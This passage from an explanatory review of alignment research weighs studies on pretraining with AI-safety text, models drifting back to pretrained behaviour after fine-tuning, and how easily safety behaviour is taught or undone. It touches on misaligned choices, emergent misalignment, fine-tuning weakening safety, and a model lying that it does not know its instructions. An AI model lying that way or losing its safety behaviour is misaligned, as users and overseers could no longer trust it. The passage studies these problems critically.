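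The two studies' results agree for scenarios that resemble the documents. Even the scenarios that Tice and colleagues held back were two-choice questions written by the same AI model, so they may have been closer to the training material than they seem. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that other kinds of documents might work better. The third model also had less training overall, so the study can't separate the effect of AI safety text from that of extra training. The evidence that pretraining text shapes an assistant's answers is so far much better than the evidence that it shapes an agent's actions.

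### Whether models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. In their theory, a dataset's size plays the part of a spring's stiffness. If $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta D_i$ is how far further training moves the model away from it, then:

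$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta D_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta D_2$$

With a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, a disturbance would move the model about a thousand times further from the alignment data. But the derivation ignores the order in which the model learned its data, which seems to matter a great deal. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many of these tokens throughout.

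To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' responses, and later versions on earlier versions' responses. The second direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions use different text, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier versions' responses were easier to predict.

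They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to continue film reviews positively, then on smaller sets of negative reviews. Models with more positive training lost their positivity faster at first, and the decline then slowed. The same happened with safety conversations. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. Longer pretraining had a similar effect on TinyLlama, a small open model.

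Ji and colleagues read this as a stronger pull towards pretraining in larger models. A simpler explanation for the fast initial drop is that larger models need less data to learn anything, including the opposite of what they have just learned. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training models towards a behaviour that is rare in pretraining text and checking whether larger models still change faster. The size comparison also covers only three models from one family, and Ji and colleagues leave measuring how elasticity changes with size to future work.

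### Cheap to instil, cheap to lose

If adapting a model takes little data, a small amount should be enough to teach good behaviour or undo it. Researchers have repeatedly found that a little further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the new data is harmless. Recovery can also take little data. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small number of benign examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment, even when they came from an unrelated narrow task.

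The first half depends on what counts as good behaviour. LIMA learned an assistant's manner from 750,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens at the end of base training, which is under 0.1% of the total but nearly 700 times LIMA's dataset. OpenAI used a similar amount and found no consistent effect on realistic tests. Developers can teach a model to sound like a considerate assistant with little data, but it is still unknown whether little data is enough to make it behave like one in unfamiliar situations.

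Aligning a model may also be harder than misaligning it, because a developer wants good behaviour to hold everywhere, while a failure in only a few kinds of situation can do serious harm. The claim that larger models will be both easier to align and easier to misalign is an inference from separate experiments, none of which measured both kinds of difficulty in the same models at several sizes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found short programs that adapt a model to maths or translation, but they didn't test honesty or refusals, so their results don't settle the question either.

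Developers should repeat their safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. Marks and colleagues also recommend asking what each training example implies about the assistant's character. If a company wants its model to keep its instructions confidential, it could reward the model for answering that it can't share them or for claiming not to know them. The second answer is a lie, and Marks and colleagues expect a model rewarded for it to become more willing to lie about other things.
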